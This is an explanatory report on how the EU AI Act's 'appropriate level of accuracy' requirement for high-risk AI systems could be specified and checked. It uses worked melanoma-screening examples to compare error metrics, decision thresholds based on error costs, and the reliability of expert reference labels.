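# Accuracy requirements for high-risk AI systems: why they are hard to specify, benchmark and check

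## What the law asks for and what an accuracy specification contains

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and imposes stricter duties on systems that could do more harm. It bans a few practices, leaves most software alone, and regulates a class of "high-risk" systems in between, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps a doctor judge a scan. Before selling these systems in the EU, their makers must meet a set of requirements, including an "appropriate level of accuracy".

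The Act gives no figure for the required level of accuracy. It also doesn't specify how to measure accuracy, which data to use, or whose judgment of the right answer to measure against. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies to fill some of these gaps with "accuracy specifications".

### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I of the Act lists EU product-safety laws, including those on toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system qualifies this way only if it meets two conditions. It must be a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check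 by an outside body before sale.

A part can be a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. Software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance is meant to save energy, but under the guidelines it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion. Software that only schedules heating around a household's habits is not one, because a fault would cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

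Other systems are high-risk because of how they are used, and Annex III lists these uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page mentions exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits. Annex III also covers uses in policing, border control and the courts, with exceptions for some systems that play only a minor part in a decision.

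Much depends on a system's "intended purpose", the Act's term for the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider develops the system and places it on the market, while the deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses it under its own authority. The European Commission warns in its draft guidelines that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

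A system's intended purpose helps determine whether it is high-risk, and is also the standard for judging its accuracy. The provider therefore writes the description against which others will judge its product. For example, a mole checker described as "for doctors examining a suspicious mole" would be tested differently from one described as "for anyone with a phone".

Some high-risk systems do not come directly under the accuracy duty. Most of the Act does not apply to the products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars, aircraft and trains. Accuracy requirements reach these products only through their own sector's rules, which EU lawmakers must write with the Act's requirements in mind. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved machinery into Section B in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, provides the law's full text online in *Digital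 Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Medical devices stayed in Section A, so the duty covers them. But the amending law allows the Commission to limit particular requirements for Section A products where the sector's own law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements are limited.

### What the Act requires on accuracy

Article 15(1), as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. The Act treats accuracy separately from robustness,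 which concerns how well a system copes with errors and faults, and from cybersecurity, which concerns deliberate attacks.

Recital 74, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles and help courts interpret them, gives "appropriate" some content. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 74*, the level should fit the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Commission has elsewhere defined that phrase as a developed stage of technical capability that the field accepts as good practice. It need not include research that is still experimental, so providers don't have to match the best newly published results. But the standard changes over time, and a level that is respectable in 2028 could look poor in 2033.

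The recital also mentions EU law on weighing and measuring instruments as a related field, and encourages the Commission to work with metrologists. The comparison makes AI accuracy seem somewhat easier to measure than it is, because a kilogram has one agreed definition, while two recruiters may well disagree about who is a suitable candidate.

Providers have to put their accuracy figures in two places. One is the instructions for use, which go to the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out what they must contain:

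- the level of accuracy, with its metrics, against which the provider tested the system and which the deployer can expect;
- any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level;
- "when appropriate", the system's performance for the particular groups of people on whom deployers will use it, and specifications for the input data.

The technical documentation lets authorities and outside assessors judge whether the system complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain, including the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, and dated and signed test reports. Providers must give the expected overall accuracy and the accuracy for specific groups, and explain why their performance metrics suit the system. They must also describe how they will evaluate performance after the sale, which makes the lifecycle requirement somewhat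 more concrete.

Because of this division, a hospital that buys a triage tool will learn from the instructions which metric the provider used and what the tool scored, but the provider's reasons for choosing that metric are in a file written for the authorities. Annex IV explicitly requires the provider to justify the metric, but not to explain why the level of accuracy is good enough. Article 9, on risk management, comes closer to requiring this. Before testing, providers must define metrics and thresholds that suit the intended purpose, but they choose both themselves.

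### Accuracy in law and accuracy in statistics

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the number of correct outputs divided by the number of all outputs. The Act uses the word more broadly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the formal order for standards under the Act, defines accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The Commission distinguishes this from "statistical accuracy", its name for the fraction of correct outputs, which is one of several possible metrics.

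*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites an app that claims to detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that software which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Such software would have high statistical accuracy but hardly any accuracy in the legal sense.

To say what is wrong with such a tool, one needs a few terms for error. Suppose that a tool examines 10,000 moles, of which 200 are melanomas. (The numbers are invented.) A "positive" case is one that has the condition, here melanoma. The tool either flags a mole or clears it, which gives four possible outcomes:

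| | Melanoma | Harmless mole |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool flags it** | 190 true positives | 1,960 false positives |
| **Tool clears it** | 10 false negatives | 7,840 true negatives |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all cases that are positive | 200 / 10,000 = 2% |
| Sensitivity | Share of positive cases that the system flags | 190 / 200 = 95% |
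| Specificity | Share of negative cases that the system clears | 7,840 / 9,800 = 80% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are positive | 190 / 2,150 ≈ 9% |
| Statistical accuracy | Share of all outputs that are correct | 8,030 / 10,000 ≈ 80% |

A tool that cleared every mole would beat this one on statistical accuracy, with 98%, and miss all 200 melanomas. The arithmetic behind that is short:

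statistical accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

With a prevalence of 2%, sensitivity has a weight of 0.02 in overall accuracy and specificity has a weight of 0.98. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from the accuracy figure about how many cancers the tool finds, which is presumably what the buyer wants to know.

Precision also depends on prevalence. In the example, roughly ten of every eleven patients whom the tool flags are healthy. If the same tool were used at a specialist clinic where 20% of the moles are melanomas, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, precision would rise from about 9% to about 54% without any change to the software. A precision figure therefore means little unless the provider also describes the patients it was measured on.

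### Why the Act states a result and leaves the detail to standards

Article 15 deliberately sets no accuracy figure. It follows a decades-old pattern in EU product law, now called the New Legislative Framework. Lawmakers write "essential requirements", which state the results a product must achieve or the risks its maker must control. Technical experts then work out the means in standards, so the European Parliament doesn't have to rewrite the law on lifts each time engineers design a better brake. AI adds a further reason, because the same sentence in Article 15 has to cover systems that check moles, score credit and match faces at a border, and no single figure would make sense for all of them.

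The relevant standards are harmonised standards, which two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft at the Commission's request. If the Commission finds that a standard satisfies the legal requirements, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Systems that follow the standard then have a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must accept that they meet the requirements the standard covers unless the authorities can show otherwise.

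The presumption spares a provider much of the argument over whether its system complies. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it has to describe its own solutions in detail in the technical documentation and persuade the authorities that they are sufficient. But the presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, and as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, the provider remains fully responsible for meeting the law itself.

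In its order for the accuracy standard, the European Commission asks for both a procedure and specifications. The procedure has to make providers select, declare, measure and validate their metrics and levels, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The specifications have to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and, "where justified", include metrics and "suitably defined levels" for certain kinds of system. The standards bodies could therefore set figures for, say, one type of biometric system, but they aren't obliged to do so for any particular type.

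The accuracy standard is still being drafted, so for now providers have only the wording of the Act. Under the New Legislative Framework, an essential requirement should be precise enough for providers and authorities to assess compliance without a standard. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that the accuracy requirement is easy to use this way. They argue that lifts and machinery are simpler to specify, whereas assessing an AI model's performance depends on statistics, the setting, and a judgment about which errors people should have to accept. They found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court ruling that explains what level of accuracy is appropriate.

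### When the duty applies

Like the standards, the high-risk rules have been delayed. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. Its preamble gives the late standards and slow preparations in the member states as reasons.

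Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the same dates.

Under the amended Article 111 in the Future of Life Institute's edition, the high-risk rules apply to a system placed on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool that a company launches in the autumn of 2027 and leaves largely unchanged could therefore stay outside the accuracy duty for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change. AI components of the EU's own large databases for borders and security have until 31 December 2030 if they went into service before August 2027.

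Accuracy duties also exist outside the EU. Under US federal device rules, makers of software that triages radiology images must show through performance testing that the triage works.

### The six parts of an accuracy specification

An accuracy specification is a statement precise enough for two people to test the same system separately and agree on whether it passed. For a mole-triage tool it might read as follows, again with invented figures:

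> The tool must flag at least 95% of melanomas and clear at least 80% of harmless moles in adults whose family doctor has photographed a suspicious mole. An outside laboratory must test it on 5,000 consecutive patients from clinics that supplied no training data, comparing its results with biopsy or a year's follow-up.

The sentence has six working parts. The Act contains no such list, but most of the parts have some footing in its text.

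| Part | In the example | Nearest provision in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Task and conditions of use | Triage of adults, on a family doctor's photographs of suspicious moles | Intended purpose; circumstances that affect accuracy (Article 13) |
| Measure | Sensitivity and specificity | Declared metrics (Article 15(3)); reasons for them (Annex IV) |
| Reference labels | Biopsy or a year's follow-up | Description of labelling procedures (Annex IV) |
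| Test data | 5,000 consecutive patients from new clinics | Main characteristics of the test data (Annex IV) |
| Acceptance threshold | At least 95% and at least 80% | "Appropriate level" (Article 15(1)) |
| Way of checking | An outside laboratory's test | Signed test reports (Annex IV); conformity assessment |

A weakness in any one part of the specification can undermine the others. If the specification required only sensitivity, a tool that flagged every mole would pass with 100%. If it didn't mention the family doctor's photographs, the provider could test on sharp images from a specialist's camera. If the test data came from the clinics that supplied the training data, the tool would look more accurate than it is, because it would have been trained on images from the same equipment and perhaps the same patients.

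The reference labels, the answers that the test counts as correct, need just as much care. If they came from a dermatologist's opinion of each photograph instead of a biopsy, a melanoma that the dermatologist mistook for a harmless mole would be labelled harmless. The test would then count it as an error when a tool correctly identified the melanoma.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the problem a little differently, into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them on representative data, and where to set the threshold. Their main point, which also applies to all six parts, is that these choices look technical but determine who bears the errors. In the example, a sensitivity of 95% means that the tool may send one melanoma patient in twenty home, and a specificity of 80% means that one healthy patient in five may face a needless referral. Someone has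 to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. The Act requires the provider to publish the two percentages, but its only standard for the trade-off is that accuracy be "appropriate".

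## Choosing the measure of error

The mole-triage specification used sensitivity and specificity, but a provider can declare other measures if it justifies them. *Metrics for artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), a reference work for radiology, lists 207 measures. The choice of measure often determines which of two systems looks better, and a change in the mix of patients can reverse the result.

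### A worked example

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a health service uses a skin-lesion tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to screen 10,000 people, 100 of whom have melanoma. The tool finds 90 of the melanomas and misses 10. It also raises 990 false alarms among the 9,900 people without melanoma.

Its statistical accuracy is 90%, and again a program that always answers "benign" does better, with 99%. Its precision is 90 / 1,080, or 8.3%, and its F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and sensitivity, is 15%.

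Now suppose a referral clinic uses the same tool on patients whose doctors already suspect a melanoma, and 30% of them have one. Among 10,000 such patients, the tool finds 2,700 melanomas, misses 300 and raises 700 false alarms. Because melanoma is more common in this group, precision rises to 79% and the F1 score to 84%. A provider that tested the tool only at the clinic could truthfully declare an F1 score of 84%, but a screening service that bought it on that basis would get a score of 15%.

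We can compare this tool (tool A) with tool B, which raises fewer alarms and has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%.

| | Screening: A | Screening: B | Screening: always "benign" | Clinic: A | Clinic: B | Clinic: always "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 900 | 3,000 |
| False alarms | 990 | 198 | 0 | 700 | 140 | 0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 90.0% | 97.7% | 99.0% | 90.0% | 89.6% | 70.0% |
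| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 84% | 50% | 90% | 84% | 50% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 26.1% | none flagged | 79.4% | 93.8% | none flagged |
| F1 score | 15.3% | 38.0% | 0% | 84.4% | 80.2% | 0% |

In screening, tool B scores higher than tool A on statistical accuracy, precision and F1, but lower on balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). At the clinic, tool A scores higher on all of these measures except precision.

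A and B could even be the same program with different decision thresholds. Tools like these usually score each lesion and flag those that score above the threshold, so raising it could turn A into B.

### What the common measures leave out

In these formulas, TP, FP, FN and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, and N is their total.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
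|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | Which kind of error the tool makes |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | How many false alarms come with each case found |
| F-beta | (1 + β²) TP / [(1 + β²) TP + β² FN + FP] | True negatives |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUROC) | Share of all melanoma–benign pairs in which the melanoma gets the higher score | Errors at the threshold in actual use |
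| Expected calibration error | Sum over risk groups of (group size / N) × \|average predicted risk − actual share of positives\| | Whether the tool can tell patients apart |

Under balanced accuracy, the program that always answers "benign" scores only 50%, however rare melanoma is. But the weight of a missed melanoma relative to a false alarm depends on the prevalence, not on a judgment about how harmful each error is. In the screening example, there are 99 healthy people for every patient with melanoma, so one missed melanoma lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms. At the clinic, one missed melanoma lowers the score only as much as about 2.3 false alarms.

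The F-beta score gives more weight to sensitivity as its setting β rises, and F1 is the score when β = 1. Because the formula ignores true negatives, the result depends on which answer the provider calls "positive". In screening, the same outputs from tool A have an F1 score of 15% if melanoma is the positive class and 95% if "benign" is.

The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every decision threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) measures how well a tool ranks patients, and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. If A and B are the same program at two decision thresholds, they have the same AUROC, so this measure can't help a hospital choose between them.

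AUROC also doesn't measure whether a model's probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and advanced surgery. If someone divided all its probabilities by 100, even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery, but the AUROC would stay at 0.91.

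Calibration measures fill that gap. A tool is calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the disease. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 23% more of them had cancer than the model predicted. The expected calibration error was 0.091, but this measure doesn't show whether the risks were too high or too low, and it depends on how the tester groups the patients. A program that gave every person in the screening example a 1% risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to refer.

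Even sensitivity is an average over cases that may differ widely. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) gives the example of software that identifies plasma cells, a type of white blood cell. The software could do well on typical cells but fail on an abnormal variant that is most common in high-grade disease, where the right answer matters most for treatment.

### From error costs to a decision threshold

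A more direct approach is to put a cost on each kind of error. Let C_FN be the harm of missing a melanoma and C_FP the harm of a needless referral, each compared with the right decision for that patient. Suppose that the tool gives a patient a probability p of having melanoma. Referring the patient does harm only if the lesion is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Clearing the patient does harm only if the lesion is a melanoma, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Referral is at least as good when

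(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

and rearranging this gives the decision threshold:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed melanoma is nine times as bad as a needless referral, the tool should flag everyone with a risk of 10% or more. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Statistical accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. Few medical or legal decisions fit that assumption. The researchers also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy.

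The threshold formula works only if p is a realistic probability. In the ADNEX study, Van Calster and colleagues corrected the model's underestimated risks and kept the threshold at 10%, so more women's estimated risks exceeded it. By the published percentages, the corrected model found about 13 more cancers and recommended advanced surgery for about 105 more women with benign tumours. At a 10% threshold, finding one cancer is worth nine such operations, so the correction was a slight improvement (13 × 9 = 117, against 105). Yet statistical accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, so a regulator who judged the model by either measure would have preferred the version with the wrong probabilities.

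The choice between tools A and B also depends on how harmful each type of error is. In screening, tool A's errors do a total harm of 10 × C_FN + 990 × C_FP, and tool B's do 30 × C_FN + 198 × C_FP. Tool A is better if a missed melanoma is more than about 40 times as bad as a needless referral, and tool B is better below that ratio. Below about 3, it would be better still to flag nobody. At the clinic, tool A is better if the ratio is above 0.93, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is.

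### Why the costs are value judgements

Research can establish how fast an untreated melanoma spreads or how often a biopsy leaves a scar, but not how many scars and anxious weeks are as bad as one late diagnosis. When Van Calster and colleagues asked clinicians from several countries about ADNEX, the risk thresholds they considered reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon using a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 needless advanced operations for each cancer treated, compared with up to 1.5 at 40%.

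The mathematics works with any costs, including ones that would be strange to use in a clinic. *CS-AF* (2020), a paper on classifying skin lesions, tests its method with one table of costs that penalises errors on cancers most heavily, and with another that reverses the order and penalises errors on benign lesions most heavily.

Who bears the consequences of each error also matters. A health service pays for needless referrals, while patients suffer from missed cancers. Patients also differ in what they value. Flores and colleagues mention prostate cancer screening, where men may all want to survive but differ on how bad they would find the side effects of treatment.

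When people disagree about the right threshold but agree on a plausible range, Flores and colleagues propose averaging a tool's performance over that range only. They tested this on four models of breast cancer risk, which doctors use to decide whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended thresholds for offering it include 1.66%, 2% and 3%. One model, trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, so lower is better.) But the ordinary Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold from 0% to 100%, including many that no doctor would use here. When the researchers averaged performance only over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the same model came first.

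An accuracy specification could use this method without settling the exact cost ratio, but someone would still have to choose the range.

### Selecting measures and combining them

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues distinguish four choices, the first two of which are selecting metrics and balancing them. They note that neither the AI Act nor existing technical standards specify how a provider should justify its choice of metric. An outside assessor may therefore find it hard to tell whether the provider chose its metric carefully or for convenience.

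One way to express a judgement about harm in numbers is to multiply the penalty for one type of error by a factor, U. This assumes that a valid U exists. If a missed melanoma leads to a death and a false alarm wastes a specialist's time, U puts a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service on a common scale, and some philosophers deny that such a scale exists.

A screening service that picks tool A over tool B accepts 792 more false alarms to find 20 more melanomas, or about 40 for each extra melanoma, even if it never names a ratio. The objection still has some force, because another service with the same facts could reasonably choose tool B, and a formula with one official U would make that choice look like an arithmetic mistake. A specification that uses a cost ratio should therefore present the ratio as a decision and identify who made it.

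The second choice is whether to merge several measures into one score. A single score is easy to compare with an acceptance threshold, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that it makes the priorities behind it harder to see. The F-beta score, for example, can favour the more harmful tool even when β is chosen to reflect how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose a regulator considers a missed melanoma 30 times as bad as a needless referral and sets β² to 30. In screening, tool A then scores higher than tool B, 68% against 66%, although tool B does less harm at that ratio.

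They consider it more transparent to report each measure separately. The Act already requires accuracy figures for specific groups of people, and they suggest that the same reasoning may apply to separate measures, though this isn't in the Act. They concede that someone must still balance the measures when setting a minimum for each.

Van Calster and colleagues are more critical of separate minimums. They write that requiring at least 90% sensitivity, though it sounds reasonable, can imply very different decision thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence. The mole-triage specification, which sets minimums of 95% and 80%, has this weakness. A tool with 94% sensitivity and 99% specificity would fail it, even though among the 10,000 moles it would miss two more melanomas than the original tool and raise 1,862 fewer false alarms.

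A specification can require both separate figures and a measure that weights errors by their consequences. Separate figures are better for informing a buyer, while the weighted measure is better for choosing between tools once someone has decided on the weights.

### Metrics Reloaded and what followed

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Methods* in 2024), a paper from biomedical imaging, is the most systematic attempt to turn the choice of metrics into a procedure. It presents recommendations from a consortium of 73 experts, who voted on proposals over several rounds in a Delphi process. Each part of the final scheme needed more than 75% agreement. A companion paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), lists the formulas and known pitfalls of individual metrics.

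The user starts by describing the task in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties that affect the choice of metric. Some concern the data, such as whether one class is rare and whether the test set has the same prevalence as the target population. Others concern the purpose, such as whether some errors are worse than others. For a task like sorting images of skin lesions, which is one of the consortium's own examples, the user then works through four steps:

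1. Choose a measure that covers all the classes together. If some confusions are worse than others, this should generally be expected cost, the average cost of the tool's errors.
2. Add a measure for each class separately, such as F-beta.
3. Add a measure that covers many decision thresholds, by default AUROC.
4. Add a calibration measure if the predicted probabilities matter.

The procedure would catch many bad choices, including the use of plain accuracy for screening. But users must decide for themselves how serious each kind of error is, because the procedure provides no way to work this out. Maier-Hein and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no quantitative way to show that one set of metrics is better than another, so the procedure rests on expert agreement and on trying it out on examples.

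The consortium released code for its metrics, and others have built on the framework. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes a program that selects metrics by following the framework's rules, which are written into its instructions. The program takes what information it can from the user's description and asks for anything critical that is missing.

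Expert agreement has not lasted on every point. Van Calster and four of his co-authors also belonged to the Metrics Reloaded consortium, which allows accuracy, balanced accuracy and F-beta in suitable cases. Their later review covers 32 measures for models that support medical decisions, and advises against all three. It singles out F1 as the only measure that fails both of its tests: whether correct probabilities get the best expected score, and whether the measure either handles error costs properly or leaves them out altogether. It recommends AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit:

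net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the decision threshold, and the last fraction is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a case. The review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. By contrast, a reporting guideline for orthopaedics, *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, calls F1 "particularly important" for data in which one class is rare, so a provider could cite respectable guidance for or against F1.

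The argument against F1 seems stronger for tools that decide who gets treated, because in the ADNEX result the score fell as the decisions got slightly better. The argument is weaker for tasks such as finding every lesion in a scan, where nobody can count the true negatives.

### What a specification must fix

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated content moderation, but doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, warn that platforms could report whichever metric makes them look best. They argue for precision and sensitivity, because wrongly removing a lawful post and leaving up an illegal one affect different fundamental rights.

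For two declared figures to be comparable, a specification must define the metric, which answer is positive and what counts as one case. If a tool has a specificity of 90% per mole and its errors are independent, a person with 20 harmless moles has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. If everyone tested had 20 such moles, one provider could declare a specificity of 90%, counting moles, and another 12%, counting people, for the same performance.

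The specification must also set the decision threshold, or the relative weights of false positives and false negatives that determine it. It must state the prevalence if it uses precision, F-beta or statistical accuracy, and the settings for any combined measure, such as β or the way a calibration measure groups patients. Tools that answer in free text need other measures, since their outputs can't always be classed as simply right or wrong.

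Much of this becomes easier if providers publish the four counts, TP, FP, FN and TN, at the declared threshold. Wei and colleagues point out that anyone can calculate accuracy, precision, sensitivity or F1 from them. A screening service could use the counts to estimate tool A's precision among its own patients, assuming that sensitivity and specificity are the same for those patients. The counts also show how many melanomas the test included, and so how much chance may have affected the result. Calculating AUROC and assessing calibration require the individual scores, which a provider would have to keep for an assessor.

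Even when two figures share the same formula, threshold and prevalence, one may come from patients who were easier to diagnose. Van Calster and colleagues advise against comparing models using results from different datasets, and stress the value of testing competing models on the same patients.

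## Deciding what counts as the right answer

Even when two tools are tested on the same patients, someone has to determine which patients had the disease. Every error rate compares a tool's outputs with reference labels, so it measures agreement with whoever supplied those labels. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues chose melanoma as their example partly because it comes with "gold-standard" labels, which keeps the analysis simple. Many other high-risk uses have weaker labels. A pathologist can examine a mole under a microscope, but a recruiter has no comparable way to find out whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well.

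### When a better test exists

A biopsy is the better test for melanoma. A doctor removes the mole and a pathologist examines the tissue, so the label is based on more information than the tool gets from a photograph. Few high-risk uses have labels this good, but even biopsy results are less certain than the phrase "confirmed by biopsy" suggests.

In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues showed eight expert pathologists the slides of 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals. The experts classified each lesion as an invasive melanoma, a non-invasive melanoma, a harmless mole or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%.

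Only three of the 96 invasive melanomas more than 1 mm thick failed to get a majority among the eight experts, compared with 34 of the 103 thinner ones. All eight agreed on just 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas. Unfortunately, screening most often detects early melanomas.

Each lesion already had a diagnosis from a hospital pathologist, the usual source of labels. The panel disagreed with that diagnosis in 14.9% of cases, so a tool that matched the panel on every lesion would score only about 85% in a test that used the hospitals' diagnoses. The panel may also have been wrong in some cases, because its members worked from digital slides without the extra tissue stains that can help when a diagnosis is in doubt. One hospital routinely used such stains on doubtful lesions and required a second pathologist to check every melanoma diagnosis. Its diagnoses matched the panel's for 94% of its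 lesions, compared with 81% to 83% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare.

### When experts disagree

The common remedy for disagreement is an adjudication panel, in which several experts label each case and a rule settles the cases they disagree on. The rule can change many of the labels. In the melanoma study, the most experienced panel member decided the 72 lesions that had no majority. That pathologist also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the other seven. Of the 199 lesions labelled "invasive melanoma", 37 got the label from that pathologist's casting vote.

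It is also not safe to assume that the right senior expert exists. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) compared 11 intensive-care consultants' ratings of the same 60 sets of patient readings on a five-point severity scale. The consultants' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.38, compared with 0.70 for the melanoma panel. A kappa of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 cases from another database. The average agreement between pairs of models was 0.26.

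Because the database recorded whether each patient left intensive care alive or died there, the researchers could also compare ways of combining the consultants' ratings. They found no clear "super expert", and majority voting consistently produced models that were worse than the best available. Using only the consultants whose ratings a model could learn to reproduce usually worked better, but this method selects for consistency, and a consultant can be consistently wrong.

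Instead of reducing the labels to one, a provider could keep them all and report a tool's score separately for lesions on which all eight pathologists agreed and lesions on which they split five to three. This is more informative, but it multiplies the cost of labelling, and a specification would still have to define what a tool should do with a five-to-three case. Testing only on the unanimous cases would be cheaper but would overstate the tool's accuracy, because those cases are easier.

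In practice, the number of people who label test data varies widely. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets that developers and researchers used to test eye-imaging tools. One person labelled the images in 17% of them, two people in 26% and three or more in 25%. The number wasn't reported for the remaining third. The labellers usually worked from the same images as the tool, so neither could detect disease that the images didn't show.

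Some of the studies with a single grader added a further review only where the tool and the grader disagreed. For a yes-or-no label, this can raise the tool's score but never lower it. When the review overturns the grader, an answer that was counted as an error becomes correct, but nobody looks for cases where the tool and the grader made the same mistake.

Buyers may not be able to find out about any of this. The EU's medical device regulation does not require makers to disclose exactly which ground truth they used, according to *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*. The AI Act requires a description of labelling procedures in the technical documentation but not in the instructions for use.

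### How wrong labels distort a score

Suppose a test contains 1,000 moles, 100 of them melanomas, and the people who label them are right about 95% of the melanomas and 95% of the harmless moles. (These numbers are invented.) They label 95 melanomas correctly and miss five. They also label 45 harmless moles as melanomas, so 140 moles carry the melanoma label.

On this test, a perfect tool would flag the 100 real melanomas. Only 95 of those are among the 140 moles labelled as melanoma, so its measured sensitivity would be 68%, and it would fail the mole-triage specification, which requires 95%. A tool that had learned to copy the labellers, including their mistakes, would score 100% on every measure.

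| Tool | True sensitivity | True specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 68% | 99% |
| Makes errors unrelated to the labellers' errors | 90% | 90% | 64% | 90% |
| Copies the labellers | 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

If the tool's errors are unrelated to the labellers', the measured figure follows from a short formula:

measured sensitivity = q × true sensitivity + (1 − q) × true false-alarm rate

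Here q is the precision of the labels, the share of moles labelled as melanomas that really are melanomas (95 / 140). Precision is lower for rarer conditions, so labelling errors distort their measured sensitivity most. If only 2% of the moles were melanomas, the same labellers would give the perfect tool a measured sensitivity of 28%. Wrong answers in public benchmarks distort scores in the same way.

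The last row of the table is more worrying for a regulator, because the test result would not reveal the problem. The danger is also realistic, since developers often train and test a tool on labels from the same source. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* separates random noise in labels from "reference bias", which pushes them consistently in one direction. A larger panel averages out the noise but not a bias that its members share. Panels can even create a bias if each clinician sees earlier clinicians' diagnoses. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, warns that a model may look accurate because it reproduces past clinical bias, and advises testing it under alternative assumptions about the labels.

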